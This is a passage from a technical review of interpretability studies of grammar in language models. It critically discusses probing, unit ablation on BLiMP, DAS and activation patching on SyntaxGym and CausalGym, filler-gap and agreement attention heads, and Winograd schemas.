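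To remove more of the property, Jiang kept training new classifiers and removing the direction each one found, until classifiers did no better than chance or the number of directions reached a limit. Amnesic probing, a 2021 method, had already used this kind of repeated removal to test whether a model depends on a property. Jiang compared the damage with that from removing equally many random directions. On the parity and permutation tasks, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy after the removal of one direction. After the removal of the whole set, they lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 4% for random directions.

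This reverses the conclusion that the small drops had suggested. However, the random sets are the same size but may carry less of the activations' variation, so some of the damage could come from removing other useful information along with the property. One network still solved the parity task at full accuracy after the removal, even though a new classifier could no longer read the answer. It may have kept the information in a nonlinear form that these classifiers cannot detect.

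Jiang also found that the layer where a classifier is most accurate is often not the layer where removing its direction does the most damage. In a version of Pythia-160M retrained to track brackets, classifier accuracy peaked at 98.8% at layer 11, the last layer (counting from 0). Removing the direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by an average of 30 percentage points, although this varied widely between runs. In Pythia-410M, classifier accuracy peaked at layer 22 and the damage peaked at layer 9.

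Such a gap could arise because a late layer can contain several copies of a result, which makes the result easy to read but hard to damage by removing one direction. An earlier layer may hold a less complete version that many later components depend on. But these layer comparisons removed only one direction at a time, so they measure how fragile each layer is and don't show where the computation takes place. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch for facts, where causal tracing did not identify the best layer to edit.

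Jiang's experiments do not include English syntax, so it is not yet known how often treebank classifiers fail the refitting test. The layer result is still relevant to *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, because Agarwal and colleagues picked the most readable layer in each model. If another layer mattered more for grammar, the trees read from it might have predicted BLiMP accuracy better.

### A direction for grammaticality

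A model could also represent whether a sentence is grammatical without a readable tree. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for this in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took the last layer's activation at the final punctuation mark and averaged it separately over grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their classifier is the difference between the two averages:

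θ = average(grammatical) − average(ungrammatical)

After centring the activations, the classifier labels a sentence with activation x as grammatical if θ · x is above zero. Because it has so little to fit, it is less able than most classifiers to learn the task on its own.

Li and Kim built the classifier from example sentences in linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP's 67 sets. For a random-label control, they shuffled the labels before computing the averages. They counted a set as a success if the real classifier was significantly better than the shuffled one and at least 5 percentage points more accurate. The success rate ranged from 13.4% for the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. This criterion is lenient, since even five of the strongest models averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English in a later experiment, where chance is 50%.

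Classifiers built from activations at a grammatical error, or at the end of the sentence, often detected the error. Those built from activations just before the error did not, as expected, because a sentence like "These dogs likes to jump" has no error until "likes". Classifiers built from one kind of error also worked on other kinds, especially in larger models.

Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable, so Li and Kim rebuilt the classifier from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A classifier that relied on probability should then have failed, but performance fell by an average of at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Making the test sentences implausible lowered performance by an average of 1.1 points. Classifiers for grammaticality sometimes detected other properties, such as plausibility or truth, but succeeded on only 11.2% of those tests,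 compared with 55.9% across different grammatical datasets.

The probability control may not rule out that the direction detects a single unexpected word. A grammatical sentence full of rare words can be improbable overall without containing any word as unexpected as "likes" after "These dogs". A direction that records whether such a word appeared recently could pass the control and work across many types of error. Li and Kim also did not alter the direction to see whether the model's word predictions changed, so the model may not use it when it predicts "like" or "likes".

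## BLiMP: units that respond to ungrammatical sentences

Li and Kim's direction for grammaticality draws on every unit in a layer. Researchers have also studied whether particular units separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and whether different rules of grammar involve the same units. They did this with BLiMP, the corpus that Agarwal and colleagues used to score models on grammar.

### How the pairs work

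*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) groups its 67 sets of sentence pairs into 12 categories (some later studies count 13). Each set tests one contrast. One pair for subject–verb agreement is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Another category covers words like "ever", which usually need a negative or a question, and includes the pair "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over".

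Scripts generated the pairs by filling templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. Some sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. Twenty people judged five pairs from each set, and the majority chose the intended sentence 96.4% of the time.

The score compares the probabilities of whole sentences, including the words after the error. A model could give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" only because "numerous" is much more likely after "are", even if "are" was no more likely than "is" after "cats".

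A model with a good average score can still fail on individual sets. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) report that Llama-3 70B scores 84.16% overall but 49.6% on a set about reflexive pronouns, where guessing would give 50%. They raised a small GPT-2 model's accuracy on this set from 37.2% to 78.9% by replacing 1% of its training text with documents containing the construction, so such failures may come from a lack of examples. These sets are a problem for localisation studies because the model produces little correct behaviour to locate.

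### A method from brain imaging

Functional localisation comes from neuroscience. Researchers scan people's brains under two conditions, only one of which requires the ability they are studying, and look for areas that respond more in that condition. Hanna and colleagues describe how researchers found the brain's language network by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of non-words. The network responds to both syntax and word meaning, whether people read or listen.

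*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) applied the same comparison to language models. Ablating the selected units harmed language performance more than ablating the same number of other units.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, replaced this broad contrast with BLiMP's narrower ones. They studied seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of the 67 sets, they ran the model on both kinds of sentence and recorded the size of every unit's activation at the last token, ignoring its sign. They then compared the two kinds with Welch's t-test:

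t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activation sizes for the two kinds of sentence, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on one kind and 1.0 on the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 500 sentences of each kind. Its t is 0.2 / √0.001, or about 6.3. If all its activations were 20 times larger, t would be the same. This partly answers Hanna and colleagues' objection about outliers, because a unit can't score well just by having large activations.

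Kryvosheieva and colleagues kept the 1% of units with the highest t-values. GPT2-XL has 48 layers of 1,600 units, so this is 768 of its 76,800 units. The 1% cutoff is arbitrary, and the method always returns that many units, however weak the differences are. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), which studies social reasoning, instead keeps every unit whose difference is statistically significant.

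### Consistent units

Kryvosheieva and colleagues split each set in half and selected units from each half separately, to check that the selection did not depend on particular sentences. Averaged over the seven models, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the set. Two random selections of 1% would share only 1% of their units.

A control used only the grammatical sentences, with a random half relabelled as ungrammatical. The two halves shared only 1.03% of their units, the overlap expected by chance. If a few extreme or erratic units ranked highest regardless of what was compared, the overlap would have been much higher.

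The consistency is therefore real, but it doesn't show that the model uses these units to judge grammar. Even the least consistent of the 67 sets reached 63%, although the models probably do badly on some of them, as the much larger Llama-3 70B does. A unit can reliably distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences even when the model doesn't reliably prefer the grammatical ones.

### What ablation adds

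Kryvosheieva and colleagues next used half of each set to select units, set those units to zero and measured the model's accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The loss ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 12.72 in Mistral and 20.91 in Gemma. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average is 3.9 points.

The comparison with random units also depends on the ablation method. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

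| Units ablated | Replacement value | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 1% | Average | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

The selected units always matter more, but the gap shrinks from 5.9 points to about 2 when the replacement is an average or when the ablation covers 5% of units. The third row is also a weaker check on zero ablation than it seems, because the two ablations were nearly the same in five of the seven models. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the replacement value as an average over all units in all layers, not each unit's own average, and in those five models it was almost zero.

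Across the 67 sets, there was no significant relationship between how consistent the units were and how much accuracy fell when they were ablated. This may be because the activations were measured at the last token. All seven models process text from left to right, so a sentence's probability depends only on predictions made before its last token, and what a unit does at that token cannot affect the score. The loss of accuracy must come from ablating the unit at earlier tokens, where it may do something else.

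Other work gives further reason to test localised units causally. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used similar contrasts to look for units involved in arithmetic and in reasoning about other people's beliefs. In 11 language models and 5 that also process images, ablating the top 1% of units did not harm performance significantly more than ablating random units or those with the lowest activations. Ablating the units selected for arithmetic even harmed reasoning about beliefs more than ablating the units selected for belief reasoning. The belief contrast used only 10 stories of each kind, so the selection was probably much noisier than one based on hundreds of BLiMP pairs. Still, the result shows that a plausible contrast can select units with no special role in the task.

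### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues' main claim is about which sets share units. They selected the top 1% of units for each full set and compared all 2,211 pairs of sets. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 sets, so they found no general "syntax unit". The closest was a unit in Gemma that was selected for 52.

The sets that test agreement shared more units with one another than with the rest of BLiMP. The eight sets on determiners and nouns ("that chair") shared an average of 68.91% of their units with one another, the six on subjects and verbs shared 40.29%, and the two on reflexive pronouns, such as "themselves" after "girls", shared 23.10%. Each of these three kinds of agreement had an average overlap of 15% to 23% with the others, compared with 6% to 8% with the rest of BLiMP.

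These percentages are shares of a fixed-size selection, so they look larger than the Jaccard index used to measure edge overlap in circuit studies. For example, two selections of 768 units that share 20% have 154 units in common and 1,382 distinct units between them, which gives a Jaccard index of only 0.11. The overlap between kinds is more interesting than the overlap within each kind, some of which is unsurprising because several sets are small variations on one template.

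The overlap in units suggests that the kinds of agreement share some machinery, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is mainly correlational. They did not ablate the shared units to see whether performance dropped on all three kinds of agreement. An obvious test would be to ablate the units selected for determiners and test the model on verbs, with units selected for some other rule as a control. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also note that looking only at the top units could miss a more widely distributed mechanism, and that a mechanism could lie along directions that combine many units.

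### Other languages

Several corpora extend BLiMP's design to other languages. RuBLiMP has 45 sets of 1,000 Russian pairs and SLING has 38 sets of 1,000 Chinese pairs. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) uses CLiMP, which has 16 sets of 1,000 Chinese pairs, and DistilLingEval, which has 82,711 German items. MultiBLiMP includes pairs for number agreement between subjects and verbs in 90 languages.

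Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their analysis in Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma. The average split-half overlap was 66% for Russian and 82% for Chinese. Some kinds of agreement again formed the most coherent categories, but others did not stand out.

The units for agreement in Russian and English overlapped by an average of 9.99%. For Chinese and English, the overlap was 2.22%, not far above the 1% expected by chance. The kinds of agreement also differ. Russian adjectives match their nouns in number, gender and case, whereas the choice of a Chinese classifier, the word that links a number to a noun, depends on properties of the object, such as its shape and whether it is animate.

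For subject–verb agreement, the overlap in units between two languages ranged from none, for pairs such as Tamil and Breton, to 71.84% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, those with more similar syntax shared more units. But closely related languages also share vocabulary and often an alphabet, so Gemma may use the same units partly because it splits their text into similar tokens.

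A more controlled study supports the link with language distance. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained separate GPT-2 models, each on English and one of 15 other languages. They collected the same number of sentences in each language and filtered out sentences that mixed languages. The overlap of neurons for English grammar again varied with the distance between languages. Unequal amounts of training text are therefore a less likely explanation, though related languages would still share words.

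### A rule of grammar or a reaction to an error

With BLiMP's pairs, the t-test tends to select units that respond to the mismatch between subject and verb. In the pair about casseroles, the subject is plural in both sentences, so a unit that records the subject's number should behave similarly in both. The t-test would miss this unit, even though the model needs the subject's number to choose the verb. Finding such units requires pairs in which both sentences are grammatical.

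Ignoring the sign of the activation also excludes some units. A unit that averages +2 on grammatical sentences and −2 on ungrammatical ones could separate them perfectly, but t is zero if its average absolute activation is the same for both.

The selected units might also respond to any unexpected word. To test this, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical BLiMP sentences with another of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the new sentences were still grammatical. On average, 13.33% of the units selected with these pairs were also among the units selected for agreement.

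They consider this overlap low enough to conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But it is just below the 15% to 23% range for different kinds of agreement, and well above the 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Agreement errors therefore overlap more with a changed noun or verb than with other grammatical errors, which is hard to explain if the units are purely syntactic.

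A single, general signal of surprise doesn't explain the results either, because it should have produced a large overlap across all of BLiMP. Some of the units may be specific to agreement, while others react to unexpected words in certain positions. The substitution test can't separate the two kinds well, because it always replaced the first noun in the sentence, while agreement errors often come at or near the end. A fairer comparison would put a surprising but grammatical word where the agreement error occurs.

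### Shortcuts in the templates

Some units could respond to features of BLiMP's templates that have little to do with grammar. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) wrote simple rules that choose between the two sentences in each pair without analysing their structure. The rules averaged 84.35% accuracy and solved 14 of the 67 sets perfectly. Choosing the sentence without "ever" is enough to solve two of the sets on words like "ever".

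A unit that merely detects "ever" would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in those sets and would appear in both halves of the data. Kryvosheieva and colleagues cite the shuffled-label control as evidence against template effects, but shuffling the labels removes any consistent difference in wording between the two groups. The control therefore can't rule out a unit that responds to a word found only in the ungrammatical sentences.

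Their search of attention and MLP outputs gives some reason to suspect such units. For words like "ever", for quantifiers and for questions with a missing noun, the selected units were mostly in the first layers, where a model can have computed little sentence structure. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues' rules score above 95% on every set in these three categories. For subject–verb agreement, where their rules score between about 50% and 74%, the units were mostly in the last layers. This pattern is only suggestive, since neither study tested whether the rules' scores are related to the units' locations.

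Mirrored sets can reveal these shortcuts. In one BLiMP set, the sentence with "that" is always grammatical and the one with a word such as "what" is ungrammatical, while another set reverses this. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues report that BabyBERTa, a small model trained on speech to children, scored 90.9% on the first and 29.1% on the second, as if it simply preferred "that". A unit that responds to "what" would have a positive t in one set and a negative t in the other, so it could not rank in the top 1% in both.

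A comparison of this kind supports Kryvosheieva and colleagues on determiners and nouns. One set changes the noun, as in "that chair" and "that chairs", and another changes the determiner, as in "that chair" and "those chair". The units selected for the two sets overlapped by 86.05%, the highest overlap in the study. Units that detect plural nouns could not explain this overlap, because the second set uses the same noun in both sentences of each pair.

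The evidence about subject-verb agreement is less clear. Units selected on BLiMP overlapped more than expected by chance with units from three other corpora, one of them built from Wikipedia sentences, so they are not specific to BLiMP's templates. But four of BLiMP's six agreement sets put the subject next to the verb, and in all six the subject is the first noun. A model could therefore succeed by matching the verb to the first noun, without identifying the subject. Sentences such as "Next to the keys, the cabinet is open" would distinguish these strategies, because a model that matched the verb to the first noun would choose "are".

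## SyntaxGym and CausalGym: pairs in which both sentences are grammatical

BLiMP's pairs don't suit activation patching. In "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", the words before the verb are identical, so a model that reads from left to right has the same activations there in both runs, and copying them across changes nothing. After the verb the activations differ, but both sentences continue with "Kayla". The error in the second sentence doesn't imply any particular next word, so the researcher cannot say what a successful patch should make the model predict.

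CausalGym, which Arora and colleagues released in 2024, avoids both problems by pairing grammatical sentence beginnings that require different next words. They generated the pairs from SyntaxGym, an older collection.

### From SyntaxGym's items to CausalGym's pairs

*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) describes the original SyntaxGym suites. Each suite tests one point of grammar, usually with 20 to 30 items, and most items have four versions. To pass one agreement item, the model must give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The author near the senators", and "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The authors near the senator". Random guessing would pass about a quarter of the time, since both comparisons must be right. Unlike BLiMP, SyntaxGym compares only the probabilities of the critical words.

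The two grammatical versions of this item differ in both nouns, so a patch between them would carry both changes. Arora and colleagues therefore turned the items into templates in which only the important slot changes. A script fills the agreement template by picking a singular subject and verb for one sentence and a plural subject and verb for the other. It fills every other slot with the same word in both sentences.

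| Slot | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The guard | The guards |
| Preposition | behind | behind |
| Other noun | the managers | the managers |
| Next word | is | are |

Words can split into different numbers of tokens, so Arora and colleagues align the sentences at the last token of each slot. They also removed by hand any words that made doubtful sentences. CausalGym has 29 tasks, 28 of them from SyntaxGym.

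Mixing words between items produces far more pairs than SyntaxGym's original items provide. For example, one template with 20 subjects, 5 prepositions and 20 other nouns gives 2,000 pairs. But these pairs all have the same structure and fill those slots with only 45 different words or word pairs, so they are much less varied than 2,000 sentences from ordinary text.

### Learning a direction

Patching a whole activation also moves information unrelated to the contrast. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Atticus Geiger and others, moves only the activation's value along one direction. If b is the activation in the sentence being changed, s is the activation in the other sentence and a is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

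b′ = b + ((s − b) · a) a

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 3) and s = (−5, 0). The value along a is 3 for b and −3 for s. The formula changes b to (−2.6, −1.8), which has the same value along a as s does, and leaves the component of b perpendicular to a unchanged. If a encodes the subject's number, the model should now predict the other sentence's verb.

DAS starts with a random direction and adjusts it to make the other sentence's next word as probable as possible after the swap, keeping the language model's weights fixed. Arora and colleagues trained each direction on 400 examples and tested it on 100 others.

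Arora and colleagues score a direction by the log odds ratio. Unlike a simple count of how often the model's preferred word changes, this measure also registers partial shifts. For two words, it equals the change in the difference between their logits. If the logit of "is" is 3 higher than that of "are" before the swap and 2 lower than that of "are" after it, the effect is 5.

### A control with arbitrary words

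A large effect doesn't show that the model uses the direction. DAS optimises the direction for its effect on the output, so it can find one that makes the model produce the right word even when the model has no mechanism of its own for producing it. Earlier work found that a variant of DAS had substantial effects even in a network with random weights.

After "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has", the next word can be "ever", but after "The consultant..." it should be "never". Pythia-14M, the smallest model that Arora and colleagues tested, was right only 38% of the time. Swapping the whole activation had an average effect of 0.10, while swapping along a direction learned by DAS had an effect of 5.50. Swapping along one direction can have a larger effect because it can create an activation that neither sentence would produce, and later layers may respond strongly to that activation.

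Arora and colleagues therefore added a control task, adapted from work on probing classifiers. They kept the sentences but replaced the right answers with arbitrary words. In a task where "John walked because" should be followed by "he" and "Jane walked because" by "she", the new answers are "dog" and "give". These words are unrelated to gender, so any success on the control comes from the method's flexibility. Selectivity is again the real result minus the control result.

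CausalGym compares DAS with several simpler ways to choose a direction, including the weights of a linear probing classifier and the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of sentence. The table gives averages over all tasks, using the slot with the largest value in each layer.

| Model | DAS effect | Classifier effect | Difference-in-averages effect | DAS selectivity | Classifier selectivity | Difference-in-averages selectivity |
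|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Pythia-410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Pythia-1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

DAS has about three times the effect of the next best method, but the classifier is more selective in every model with at least 160 million parameters. The classifier's selectivity can exceed its effect because some swaps along its direction make the wrong arbitrary word more likely. These 2024 results show that DAS works well for changing what a model predicts but is much less reliable for finding out how the model normally predicts it.

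### Two mechanisms during training

Arora and colleagues also used DAS to follow two behaviours through the training of Pythia-1B. One was the choice between "any" and "some" after sentences such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" and "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed". In the fully trained model, information about "No" appeared at "that" in the early layers, at "has" in the middle layers and at "landed" in the late layers. At step 1,000, the effect was mainly at the first word and the main verb. "Has" became important by step 2,000 and "that" by step 3,000.

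The other behaviour was a filler-gap dependency. The object follows the verb in "She bought a coat", but in "What did she buy?" the object is "what", which comes at the start and leaves the place after "buy" empty. "What" is the filler and the empty place is the gap. To handle such a sentence, a model has to detect the filler and then not predict an object after the verb.

In this task, one sentence of each pair starts like "My friend reported that the uncle forged the painting with the help of", which can continue with "him". The other has "who" in place of "that", and a full stop should follow "of". At step 2,000, the effect was at "that" or "who", at the next word ("the") and at the last word. After step 10,000, it was also at the main verb, "forged".

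In both cases, the model seems first to move the information directly to the end and later to add intermediate stops. Arora and colleagues conclude that it learns these mechanisms in discrete stages. The evidence supports the order of the changes better than their abruptness, because a gradual change between two saved versions of the model would also look like a jump. DAS also had some effect before any training, so these results cannot show when a mechanism first appears.

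### One mechanism for seven constructions

Filler-gap dependencies occur in many constructions that linguists often analyse in similar ways. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether language models also process them similarly, using pairs like these built for seven constructions.

| Construction | The two beginnings | Next word |
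|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | We know who / that the chef praised | . / him |
| Question after "wonder" | We wonder who / if the chef praised | . / him |
| Direct question | Who did / Did the chef praise | ? / him |
| Relative clause | The waiter who / and the chef praised | was / him |
| Cleft | It was the waiter / clear that the chef praised | . / the waiter |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who / That the chef praised | was / it |
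| Topicalisation | Actually, the waiter / (nothing) the chef praised | . / the waiter |

They trained DAS directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. In Pythia-1.4B, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the seventh construction than on two controls, at every word position tested in single-clause sentences. One control was subject–verb agreement. The other had the same possible next words as the seventh construction, a full stop or "him", but the choice depended on whether the verb needs an object. The transfer therefore wasn't just a general push towards a full stop.

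Transfer was stronger when the training and test fillers were both people or both things. It was weaker for embedded questions and relative clauses, and didn't seem to occur between sentences with different numbers of clauses. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) applied DAS to a smaller model trained on about 100 million words, chosen to resemble what a child might encounter by age 12. They also found signs that direct questions and topicalisation share a mechanism, though it varied with the particular words.

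Both studies looked for directions in the residual stream. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* that different attention heads could write similar information there. They returned to ordinary activation patching, which needs no training, and applied it to individual heads and MLP blocks in three Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models. They used the same seven constructions but a wider vocabulary, with several possible fillers and next words, and averaged over 200 examples for each construction.

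In Pythia-1B, heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer.head, counting from 0) stood out among the 128 heads at the last word before the gap, and they did so across the constructions. The effect of patching the residual stream at that word also rose sharply around layer 7, as expected if these heads bring information about the filler there. Prompts about capital cities, with a similar distance between the important words, produced a different pattern.

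In the other models, too, a few of the same heads were important across the constructions, although they came earlier in models with more layers. Kumon and Yanaka judge the similarity from maps of the patching effects. Copying a head's output between a question and its own counterpart shows that the head matters for that question, but the head could carry different information in a cleft. Boguraev and colleagues' transfer results help address this uncertainty, because a direction learned from some constructions also works in another.

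Kumon and Yanaka found no such common pattern for "any" and "ever". They tested eight constructions that allow these words, including negation ("No"), conditionals ("if") and superlatives ("the fastest kid that had liked any"). The important attention and MLP blocks varied between constructions, perhaps because both meaning and structure determine where the words can appear. But some of the difference from the filler-gap results could come from the templates. Every filler-gap template ends with an article, a noun and a verb, while the templates for "any" and "ever" range from "Has the actor sold" to "These are all of the students who showed".

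The effects of patching Pythia-1B's residual stream also developed at different rates across filler-gap constructions during training. For embedded questions after "know", the effects were close to their final level by step 4,000, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below their final level at step 10,000. Kumon and Yanaka attribute this difference to frequency, since embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a treebank of English web text.

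### Amplifying the three heads

Kumon and Yanaka tested whether the three heads matter beyond their own sentences by multiplying the heads' outputs by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and measuring Pythia-1B's accuracy on BLiMP. They used only pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens. On filler-gap sets, factors above 1 never lowered accuracy. Accuracy stayed the same where the model already scored near the maximum, and on most of the other sets it rose steadily as the factor increased from 0.8 to 1.5. The gains included sentences in which the gap was a subject or followed a preposition, although Kumon and Yanaka had found the heads using only missing objects.

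There was no noticeable gain on quantifiers, on words like "any" and "ever", or on the rules that link pronouns to nouns. There was also none on islands, which are parts of a sentence that a filler cannot come from, such as the "because" clause in the ungrammatical "What did she leave because he bought?" The heads therefore seem to help the model connect a filler to its gap, but not recognise where gaps are forbidden.

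Subject–verb agreement did improve, but only in sets where a phrase with another noun separates the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may handle structural dependencies more generally, in which case "filler-gap heads" could be too narrow a name. The results also fit a simpler role, carrying information from an important earlier word past the words in between. Amplifying three other heads by the same factors would show how much of the gain is specific to these three.

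A similar experiment with Gemma 3 1B used HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. HANS is designed to catch models that rely on superficial clues. Amplifying the model's filler-gap heads by a factor of 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%. The gain is small and guessing would give about 50%, so this is weak evidence of better understanding.

### Are SyntaxGym's items good enough?

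Kumon and Yanaka repeated the Pythia-1B experiment on SyntaxGym, where many scores also rose. The suite on missing subjects was among those that didn't improve, and they argue that its design may be at fault. In one of its comparisons, "the businessman" should be more surprising after "You remember who" than after "You remember that". But "You remember who the businessman" can still become a grammatical sentence, for example by continuing with "invited". In the other comparison, "showed" should be more surprising after "You remember that" than after "You remember who". But "You remember that showed" can also become a grammatical sentence, if "that" means "that thing".

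The objection that these comparisons don't test grammaticality is correct. However, Hu and colleagues designed the suites to test a model's expectations, and a model that has learned English should assign lower probability to some continuations even when they are grammatical. The suites can therefore still provide evidence about what a model has learned. The objection explains why amplifying a useful head might not raise the score, but it doesn't show that this is what happened.

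They also object that the suites are small, with about 20 to 40 items each, compared with 1,000 in a BLiMP set. With 20 items, one changed answer moves the score by 5 percentage points, so a real improvement of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. This is a good reason to prefer BLiMP for measuring small changes, although its 1,000 pairs are also variations on a template and so provide less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated pairs would.

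### Generated and natural sentences

Generated sentences make patching much easier because the researcher controls what changes, can match each word to its counterpart in the other sentence, and can produce as many pairs as the experiment needs. But a method may learn the template or its vocabulary instead of the grammar, and a circuit found with one template may not work for another.

Kumon and Yanaka tested for this by writing two templates for each construction and filling them from separate vocabularies. DAS directions trained on one template failed to generalise to the other, while activation patching gave similar results on both. This weakens the evidence from earlier DAS studies, whose training and test sentences were more alike, but patching also supports those studies' conclusion about filler-gap constructions. Patching involves no training, so it cannot overfit in the same way.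 A researcher could still choose heads that matter only for one kind of sentence, so testing them on new templates remains important.

Kumon and Yanaka also patched Pythia-1B on 20 natural sentences from the same treebank of web text, all with embedded questions. Heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 again had high scores, and the residual stream showed the same pattern, so the heads probably don't respond only to the artificial wording of the templates. But 20 sentences is a small sample, and embedded questions are one of the more common constructions, so the result provides little evidence about natural clefts or topicalisation.

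### Agreement heads in 29 languages

The unnatural text is a larger concern in Gidi and colleagues' study of verb agreement. They asked whether the same heads determine verb forms in different languages. The model had to supply the right verb form after prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. They chose this wording partly because it made the correct form most probable. It also keeps the words in the two prompts aligned.

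They tested six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each language, they patched every attention head and measured how much it restored the contrast between the two verb forms. They then correlated these effect sizes between languages within each model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the heads had the same relative importance in both languages.

Across the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject in all or most of the tested contrasts, the average correlation was 0.59. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the grammatical persons compared and the direction of the patch. Correlations between individual pairs of languages varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The heads therefore overlap considerably, but the models don't use the same set for every language.

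Gidi and colleagues also compared these languages with Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs have the same form for every subject. For this comparison, they scored heads only by the logit of the correct verb form. The important heads were much less similar between the two groups than within the first. In all six models, English was more similar to the first group when the comparison involved a form like "speaks" than when it involved only "speak".

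They conclude that models share heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. The comparison may exaggerate how much sharing depends on the operation. In Swedish, "talar" is correct after both "I" and "he", so changing the pronoun may barely affect the verb's logit. Differences between prompts easily obscure such small effects, which would lower the correlations even if the languages used the same heads. The same problem could affect English when the verb form doesn't change.

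Attention patterns offer some evidence about what the heads do. In the languages with changing verbs, the most important heads directed about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the other languages. Heads that ranked highly in two languages had similar patterns in both, with an average similarity of about 0.93. However, each pattern consists of only three shares: attention to the pronoun, to the verb's infinitive and to everything else. The last share averaged about 69%, so even heads with different jobs could have similar patterns.

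In these prompts, the pronoun comes directly before the verb, and the text resembles an entry in a grammar book. The heads may therefore be completing a conjugation table rather than finding the subject of an ordinary sentence. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to natural text. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used full sentences and found that syntactically similar languages share more agreement units. This is consistent with Gidi and colleagues' results, but it doesn't show that those units help choose the verb.

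## Winograd schemas: attention heads that settle an ambiguous pronoun

A model can choose between "is" and "are" from grammar alone, but it may also need knowledge of the world to work out what a pronoun refers to. To find where a model resolves an ambiguous pronoun, researchers have used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to.

### What the pairs control for

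The original example comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. In 2010, Hector Levesque proposed testing AI systems on such sentence pairs, and this became the Winograd Schema Challenge.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules for the challenge's sentence pairs. Both sentences must be easy for people, and the answer must not be given away by a word that can describe only one of the candidates or by words that often appear together. A pair about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic" fails because pills cannot be pregnant. A pair about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going "fast" or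 "slow" fails because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

The pairing controls for everything the two sentences share. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it gets only one right. A model that reliably gets both right must be using the changed word, but it might still be using it through a shortcut. The two exclusions are meant to rule out shortcuts, but Kocijan and colleagues admit that it is often hard to tell whether a pair satisfies them.

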